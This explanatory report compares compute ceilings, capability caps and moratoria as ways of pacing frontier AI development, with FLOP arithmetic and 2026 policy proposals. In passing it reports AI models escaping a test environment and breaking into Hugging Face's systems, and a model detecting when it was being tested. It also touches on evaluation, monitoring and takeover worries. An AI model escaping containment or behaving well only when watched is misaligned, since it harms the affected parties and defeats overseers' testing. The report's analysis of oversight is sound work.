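# Compute-based speed limits on AI development compared with moratoria

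## What the two kinds of restriction are

A speed limit on AI development lets companies keep building more capable models but restricts how fast they do it. A moratorium forbids them to train such models, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met; "halt" and "pause" mean the same thing. Both apply to frontier models, which match or exceed the best existing capabilities, and so to the few companies that can afford to build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters of either rule tend to worry that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to test and control them. They disagree about how much time that learning needs and what rivals at home and abroad would do in the meantime.

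### How a company makes a frontier model

The model starts out as a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of text and code, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. The pretraining loss measures how badly the network still predicts text it has never seen. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks of this stage as building a very large predictor whose abilities later techniques bring out.

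The main one of those techniques is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks that a computer can grade, such as repairing a faulty program, and the developer strengthens whatever led to a high score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has pointed out that this can improve a model's abilities considerably without changing its pretraining loss, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. After training, the developer runs the model for its users, which is called inference.

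The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. An outsider can estimate the total by multiplying four numbers: how many chips ran, how many operations each can do in a second, how many seconds they ran, and what fraction of their top speed they really reached. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, going by leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If the run got a third of that, a fairly typical figure, then

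25,000 chips × 3.1 × 10^14 per second × 8.2 × 10^6 seconds × 1/3 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP, fifty times larger, would have occupied at least 200,000 chips at the start of 2025. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the time and needed many of them for inference and experiments. Companies also sometimes choose smaller runs. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, and Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP in total.

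### The inputs to progress

Computation is one of three inputs to AI development. Research labour is another, and algorithms and data together are the third. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Researchers have also found that performance on the training objective improves in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as computation grows. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation that a given ability requires. Rodriguez (2026), writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares a limit on computation to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

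AI models now do some of the research work that only people used to do. Since August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in more than 90 per cent, according to company figures in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Rodriguez cites an OpenAI figure of about three days of work by its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for every day of work by a human researcher. Neither figure measures the speed of research, because the work that AI takes over may not be the work that was slowing it down.

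METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed of AI development using about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. It found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and judged that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, according to the commentator Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions but said the exact size of the effect was hard to state, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

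Using AI systems as researchers makes regulation harder in one way, because a cap on the size of training runs still allows them to look for better algorithms. But these systems run on chips, unlike human researchers, so a rule about chips can now limit research labour too.

### What a company may do the day after

Even a complete moratorium would leave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini working as before, though Rodriguez observes that many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone switching off ChatGPT. Businesses could keep finding uses for these models and researchers could keep studying them, but companies would stop training anything stronger. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one version in detail. Companies would have to use all their computation for external inference, which means running finished models for outside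 customers, and leave idle any chips they could not use that way. Some progress would still continue. The group concedes that companies might generate training data in advance and store it, and that their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

Under a speed limit, a company may keep running its training clusters, but how it may use them depends on what the rule measures. If the rule caps training compute, the company may start any run below the cap, and larger ones once the cap rises. If it limits capability, the company may use as much compute as it likes until a model reaches the permitted level in tests. The AI Futures Project also suggests dividing up a company's compute, with at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company must publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A company with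 500,000 chips could use up to 25,000 for this, about as many as trained GPT-4, though each would be much faster. Another of the group's options doesn't restrict chips, but lets companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

The two kinds of rule overlap. A ceiling that never rises amounts to a moratorium on anything above it, and the AI Futures Project's pause is its customer-share rule set at 100 per cent. Checkpoints are harder to classify. Under a checkpoint rule, a company proceeds until its model shows some dangerous ability, and must then stop until it can demonstrate control. The rule would barely slow a company with good evidence of control, but would act as a moratorium on a company with none. Rodriguez likes the logic but distrusts the tests, because OpenAI's model Astra could detect around half the time that it was being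 tested, which makes its good behaviour there weak evidence. It helps to sort such cases by what a company may do immediately without permission. A speed limit lets it train a frontier model within the ceiling, whereas a moratorium prohibits training one at all.

### What either rule needs

Both a speed limit and a moratorium need a measured quantity, a numerical limit, a way to check compliance and a penalty, and a designer has to settle them in roughly that order. For example, a moratorium worded only as "no frontier training" needs a definition of frontier training, in FLOP or in test scores, or it might cover a student adjusting a small model on a laptop. The designer must then set the limit. Inspectors must know where the large chip clusters are and be able to tell a forbidden training run from permitted inference. The penalty must be large enough that a company or country expects to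 lose more than it gains by breaking the rule.

Setting the compute ceiling is harder under a speed limit than under a moratorium, because the ceiling usually has to rise, either on a schedule or for a particular reason. Checking compliance is also harder, because a training run of permitted size looks much like one slightly over the limit. A moratorium is difficult in a different way, because someone must decide when the conditions for ending it have been met.

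Proposals often specify the quantity to be limited and little else. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, but did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). OpenAI's later essay on the subject does not settle who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

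### Why computation became the usual handle

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for regulating AI through its chips, though they credit T. Hwang with raising the idea in 2018. They argue that AI chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few firms make them.

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and that in 2023 only about 140 data centres were above 100 megawatts, the size class companies used for models like GPT-4. However, finding the building does not show what runs inside it, and most data centres mix AI with other work. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can cut its power or network connection, and only one user can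 occupy it at a time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also easy to count. An inspector can add up chips and look up the speed of each, but nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A small number of firms also dominate chip design and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government that wants to know where the chips go has few firms to ask.

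Sastry and colleagues already listed the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments might change in this way. In their summary, Heim and colleagues describe a gentler mechanism than a ceiling. A government, or an alliance of governments, could buy a large reserve of computation and use it to regulate how much the rest of the economy had. They also ask readers to keep in mind that several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI.

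Computation is easy to measure, but it is only loosely linked to what a model can do, which is the real concern. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as more computation keeps making models more capable, the most capable ones will come from a few companies with a great many chips. The record since then partly supports them. The leading models still come from a few such companies, but Kaplan's figures suggest that the single runs behind those models need not be enormous. That seems to favour rules on how a company uses all its chips over rules on the size of any one run.

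### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of November 2026

The public debate began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a moratorium. In an open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not pause. The debate resumed in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

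More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown yet, a distinction Zvi also draws in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, therefore went beyond the text. The signers also disagreed among themselves. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking.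 Although the letter is good evidence that many insiders expected AI research to speed up, it gives little support to any particular rule.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults might take over the whole internet. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that pacing does not mean halting training.

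His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside assessors, such as METR's, continuing access like an employee's, so that someone independent can confirm that it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. The assessors would have desks, badges and company computers and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026); the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.
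2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. For this the US government would have to grant an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments negotiate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei raises the possibility of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems. He compares it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and places it just at the edge of the possible.

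Infobae objected that the only step Anthropic would take alone was letting others watch it, and that any slowing depended on someone else. That was fair in September, but on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models for a time in September.

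*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five principles, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. The proposal includes a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for evolving limits on how far AI outstrips people and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. As Diario TI notes, the proposals differ mainly in who decides, since OpenAI relies on agreement among the laboratories while Amodei wants legislation.

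The leading American developers support limits; Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September plan, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, favours a halt, arguing that nobody yet knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. President Trump opposes both, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", although Amodei says a White House accord has since backed steps like embedded evaluators. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the September plan as an attempt to hold China back.

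Amodei opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is much weaker if every country stops together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would accept such a pause, and suspects that he would not. If Zvi is right, better verification alone would not persuade Amodei to support a halt, because he would still believe that companies can build the technology safely and that stopping would forgo its benefits.

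## Capping the computation used to train a model

Pachocki proposed common limits but did not say where the first would be set, whereas people have suggested specific ceilings on training compute since 2023. A ceiling is also the simplest rule to state: no company may use more than a given number of FLOP to train any one model. A company can calculate before a training run whether it would exceed the ceiling. Some proposals would keep the ceiling fixed and others would raise it, but that choice matters less than the improvement of algorithms, which lets companies build better models under the same ceiling every year.

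### A ceiling that stays still

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for an indefinite limit on the computation that goes into any one neural network. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took GPT-4 as the reference point. It had cost about 10^25 FLOP to train and could match typical people at a wide range of written tasks. Aguirre thought that this number might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He also noted a rough agreement with biology. Some estimates put the human brain at up to 10^16 operations a second, and thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so

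10^16 per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations.

The brain estimates are so rough that the match may be a coincidence. Aguirre argued more convincingly that although larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, nobody could predict which new abilities would appear above the line. He held that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below the line, and that they could decide to cross it later but could hardly go back once they had.

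*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's later essay Keep the Future Human, proposes specific limits. Governments would allow at most 10^27 FLOP in total to go into any model's output, and would let no system run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Without the speed limit, a company could run a permitted model far faster than a person thinks, or connect many copies into one system. The speed limit is still at least ten thousand times the 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second that Aguirre estimates a model like GPT-4 needs to handle text as fast as a person does. Reaching it would take roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed, and they would use up the 10^27 total in under four months.

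Aguirre separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage, and he wants a numerical limit on computation to define the first group. Regulators can handle the second group case by case. A prohibition between rival countries needs a definition that neither side can dispute, and they can agree on a count of operations much more easily than on what complex software can do. For verification, he relies on the few large companies in the chip supply chain, backed by security features on the chips.

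He acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a cap would have to be quite low to stop AI that could do serious damage. His cap is a backstop against superintelligence. For less powerful systems, he relies on licensing and strict legal liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. This liability would apply to any AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at once. He also concedes that better algorithms may require lowering the cap, and that cheaper hardware will make it apply to ever smaller clusters.

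### A ceiling that rises

Another proposal from 2023 took its form from the 2°C climate target, a single figure that countries and companies could coordinate around. Training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and the ceiling doubles roughly every eighteen months. In year Y it stands at

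log10(ceiling in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

The formula gives a limit of 10^24 FLOP for 2022, about 6 × 10^24 for 2026 and 10^26 for 2032. GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25, was already about twelve times over the limit when OpenAI released it in 2023, and the limit would not reach that level until the middle of 2028. The speed limit would therefore have been a moratorium on models as large as GPT-4 for about five years after its release. It would have been hard to win support for this, since every company without such a model would have been agreeing to stay behind OpenAI. Setting the initial limit at the size of the largest existing training run avoids this problem. A limit that started at 10^27 in 2026 and grew at the same rate would reach 10^28 in 2031.

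The usual argument for letting the ceiling rise is that hardware improves whatever the rule. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, as Moore's law predicts, chips gain about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. The cost of the largest legal run under a fixed ceiling would then halve every two years and fall about 32-fold in a decade, so more and more groups could afford to exceed the ceiling. The unused capacity is called a compute overhang. Anyone who broke the rule, or everyone once it ended, could use it to make a sudden jump.

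A ceiling that rises as fast as hardware improves keeps the overhang from growing but does not shrink it. Companies have been spending more money to increase their training runs much faster than chips improve, so a violator willing to spend at the old rate could still leap ahead. This is a reason to let the ceiling rise slightly faster than hardware improves. The 0.2 rule is only just fast enough to narrow the gap, which it would do by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of ten in twenty years. Some supporters of a stricter limit accept the overhang because they think stopping violators may be easier than learning to control very capable AI in a hurry.

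### What a ceiling does to effective compute

Both kinds of ceiling limit the size of a training run but not the methods used. The effect of this can be measured in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. It uses a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

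Fourfold growth is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, and sixfold growth is 0.78. Together they make 1.38 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 24, a year. If the efficiency gains continue regardless, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Largest run, year on year | Effective compute per year | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | × 4 | + 1.38 orders (× 24) | × 14,000 |
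| Rising by 0.2 orders a year | × 1.6 | + 0.98 orders (× 9.5) | × 860 |
| Fixed | × 1 | + 0.78 orders (× 6) | × 216 |
| Falling sixfold a year | ÷ 6 | 0 | × 1 |

Growth continues even under a fixed ceiling, which leaves 56 per cent of it, measured in orders of magnitude. The rising ceiling leaves 71 per cent. A year of unrestricted progress would take about 21 months under the fixed ceiling and 17 months under the rising one.

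To keep effective compute constant, a government would have to cut the ceiling sixfold every year. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 4.6 × 10^24 after three, well below GPT-4. (A draft treaty for a full halt, covered in a later section, would set the limit at 10^24 from the start.) After about six and a half years the limit would be 10^22, which a single H100 can perform in a year at a third of its peak speed. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few dozen data centres and end up searching for individual chips. The regulator would also need to measure each year's rise in efficiency. It could use a basket of benchmarks, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods, but it would then be relying on tests of capability as well as counts of FLOP.

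A single large cut in compute delays AI development surprisingly little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more computation than the last, so a company that loses half its compute loses less than half its progress. In the example, halving every run sets developers back 0.3 orders of magnitude, or between two and three months at the unrestricted rate. A tenfold cut sets them back just under nine months. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a slowdown, though ChinaTalk uses it to reassure Americans that their companies could give up a good deal of compute without losing the lead over China.

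### Where the calculation is weak

The example's worst fault is that it assumes efficiency rises by itself. Researchers find better methods by training many trial models, which also need chips. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how far AI has sped up AI research, lists both labour and computation for experiments as inputs to algorithmic progress. These experiments need a lot of computation. Transformer cites one estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference, leaving only around half for training runs and experiments together.

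A ceiling on each run does not restrict these experiments and could encourage them. A company barred from starting a run of 10^27 FLOP can use the same chips for a thousand runs of 10^24, and efficiency might then grow faster than sixfold. On the other hand, some methods may help only at very large scale, and researchers who cannot work at that scale would neither find them nor confirm that they work. It is unclear which effect would be larger. If a fixed ceiling halved the growth of efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude, it would leave 28 per cent of unrestricted progress rather than 56 per cent.

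Both growth rates are also past averages. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a hundredfold larger model every three years would need capacity to grow almost fivefold annually, which he called ambitious. If training runs would have grown less than fourfold a year anyway, a ceiling removes less growth than the table suggests. The sixfold efficiency estimate may now be too low, because it appeared in December 2025, before most of the acceleration described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That finding does not provide a newer annual figure.

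*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress to algorithms, compared with 56 per cent in the example. If the share is 80 per cent, freezing the size of training runs would directly remove at most a fifth of progress. The table is therefore more likely to overstate the effect of a fixed ceiling than to understate it, unless the ceiling also slows the search for better methods.

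### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP, which bears on where to set a ceiling. Many took considerably less, some of the models under 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high, according to the paper. In a March 2025 statement republished by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

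A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though it might have blocked the strongest. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In the replies, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" may not include the largest models, and supposed for the sake of argument that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks better methods have since cut the compute required by a factor of about three, so an equally capable model would now need 10^26. On the sixfold trend, a saving of that size takes seven months, so the ceiling would have delayed such a model but not prevented it.

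By Nesov's estimates, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of these models, but it might stop the next one. Nesov guesses that the training run Anthropic has postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Nesov is an outsider, however, and had just lowered an earlier estimate because of Kaplan's disclosure.

A ceiling that restrains a company as efficient as Anthropic would therefore have to be closer to 10^25 FLOP than to 10^27, which would give inspectors more organisations to monitor. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs around 37,000 H100s at a third of their top speed, while a run of 10^25 needs about 3,700, and many more organisations have that many. This is why backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Some of those plans assumed inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to matter, so that governments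 could safely let better algorithms become public. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need, which nobody yet knows. With equally good methods, a larger run still produces a better model, and Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### What counts as training compute

A cap on training computation must specify which operations count towards it. This has become difficult, according to an analysis Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of the computation that went into a model, so a rule could count pretraining and ignore the rest. Companies now also use computation in several other ways that make models more capable.

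Reinforcement learning is the most important complication for a cap on training computation, because an operation used for it can improve a model's ability as much as many operations used for pretraining. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, which likely took less than a tenth of the original pretraining compute. With that training and more time to reason, the model's score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch thinks the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much computation as pretraining. An inspector who adds the two stages together will therefore get the correct total of FLOP but a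 poor guide to the model's ability.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher, is harder to account for. DistilBERT, an early example, preserved 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities using 3 per cent of the computation used to train the teacher. A full count would include the computation used to train the student, train the teacher and generate the teacher's outputs, but current policies typically count only the student's training. This creates a loophole under a ceiling, because a company could train a teacher just below the limit and then use it to train a student that is also just below the limit. The student would benefit from both training runs, but only its own would count towards its total.

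Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, raises the same problem. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining, which Epoch considers an extreme case. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had models write whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and grading rules. Companies also train reward models solely to grade another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers gave theirs much of the credit for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the rules that Epoch examined leave this computation out.

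A ceiling on training computation does not limit how much a model can improve after training. A model that uses more computation to reason for longer, or that can run code and search the web, solves problems it would otherwise fail. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes the same Claude model a much better programmer by connecting it to outside tools. Aguirre's limit on speed would affect only enormous systems.

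A cap must specify which computation counts. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that the known scaling laws describe pretraining, that later stages usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and that remeasuring a model every time a customer adjusted it would be impractical. This was sensible in 2024, but the second argument no longer holds. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, companies were increasing the computation for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining computation grew four- to fivefold a year. Aguirre instead counts all the computation behind an output. That closes the distillation loophole, but inspectors would have to trace the earlier models used to train each model, and the computation behind a teacher model with ten students would be counted ten times.

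Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose that in doubtful cases it is better to count something harmless than to leave out something that speeds up AI progress. They apply this principle to a limit on all the computation a company uses to improve its models. Accounting is easier under such a limit because an hour on a chip counts once, whichever model it helps.

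### Reporting thresholds in EU and Californian law

The FLOP figures in the EU and Californian laws are reporting thresholds. A developer that crosses one takes on extra duties but can continue training.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, counts the computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning towards the total. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it is no longer in force.

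California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above this threshold must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. Those with revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends tens of millions on a single training run.

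Kaplan's disclosure means that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. In remarks covered by IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, his colleague McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

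Lowering a threshold would bring in more models, and the number above any fixed threshold already keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Efficiency gains, however, are a reason to lower it. California deals with this conflict by having its Department of Technology review the definitions every year. Regulators could also set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, which would keep the number of models manageable but would let the threshold rise as the industry's training runs grow.

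### Scrutiny or prohibition

Heim and Koessler think that thresholds of this kind are the right use of a FLOP count and that the count should seldom be used for more. Among the available measures, only training compute is easy to calculate, known before the run begins and open to checking by outsiders such as cloud providers. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford large runs. Compute is therefore a good first filter, but it is a poor basis for a final judgment because some large models are harmless and some small ones may be dangerous. A regulator should use the count to choose which models to test, then set the developer's obligations according to the results. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions that depend on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A hard ceiling does not allow for this, because developers may not build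 the models that would need to be tested.

Aguirre favors a cap on training computation because it applies before a model exists. He calls it dangerous to develop a system first and decide afterwards whether it is deeply unsafe, since by then the company has spent a great deal of money and wants to use the model, and someone may leak or steal it. He would also argue that rival governments would dispute test results.

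Both sides accept that compute is a crude proxy, so they disagree mostly about the consequences of a mistake. If a harmless model falls above a reporting threshold, its developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, whereas a ceiling would deprive the public of the model. A threshold is also easier to correct. Lowering California's from 10^26 to 10^25 would mean more reports, but lowering a ceiling by the same amount would outlaw runs of a size that many companies have already carried out. The 2026 figures strengthen Heim and Koessler's position, because they show that even well-informed people can badly misjudge the frontier when they choose a number.

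Aguirre's point about timing still holds, since no one can test a model before it exists. But his cap protects people only while dangerous models need more computation than it allows. He grants that algorithms may improve until the amount of computation hardly matters, and that governments would then have to base limits on capability or risk.

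## Capping measured capability or assessed risk

A government can also cap how capable or dangerous a model may be, and let companies use as much computation as they like provided their models stay below the agreed level. Regulators would not have to lower this cap each time algorithms improved, because it would still apply to a model that reached the same level with a tenth of the computation. The difficulty is that regulators would have to agree on a metric that tracks what a model can do, and companies would have a strong incentive to make their models score low on it.

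### What pretraining loss measures

Before a network sees each new token (a word or word fragment), it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text that the model has never seen. If a model gives the right tokens in a three-token line of code probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is

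(0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.03.

A better model might give them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.74. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Because a lower loss is better, a cap on capability sets a minimum loss, such as 0.70, below which no company may train a model.

### Pachocki's proposal

In a November 2026 essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki released the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which developers normally keep secret. The models were tested on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that was held back from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they can be converted into the geometric average of the probabilities that each model gave to the right tokens.

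| Loss | Average probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Small changes in loss accompany enormous changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. This is much of his case for limiting loss, since tests can only cover abilities that somebody has thought of. It is also why he sees the problem as urgent. The mathematical results came in quick succession once OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and he thinks pretraining research could see a similar surge as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with monitoring and alignment (getting models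 to do what people intend), but not fast enough to keep up.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, measured by loss and other quantities, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. The first would naturally sit just above 0.70, though he does not choose a figure. As with any checkpoint rule, the agreement would become a moratorium if developers did not reach the milestone, in this case a moratorium on better pretraining.

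Developers track loss throughout pretraining and can forecast it from smaller runs, which is a practical advantage over most measures of ability. A company would know early whether a run was going to cross the limit, and could stop it on the day it did. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a count of FLOP does not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus preferred loss to compute for that reason, in a reaction that Zvi included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

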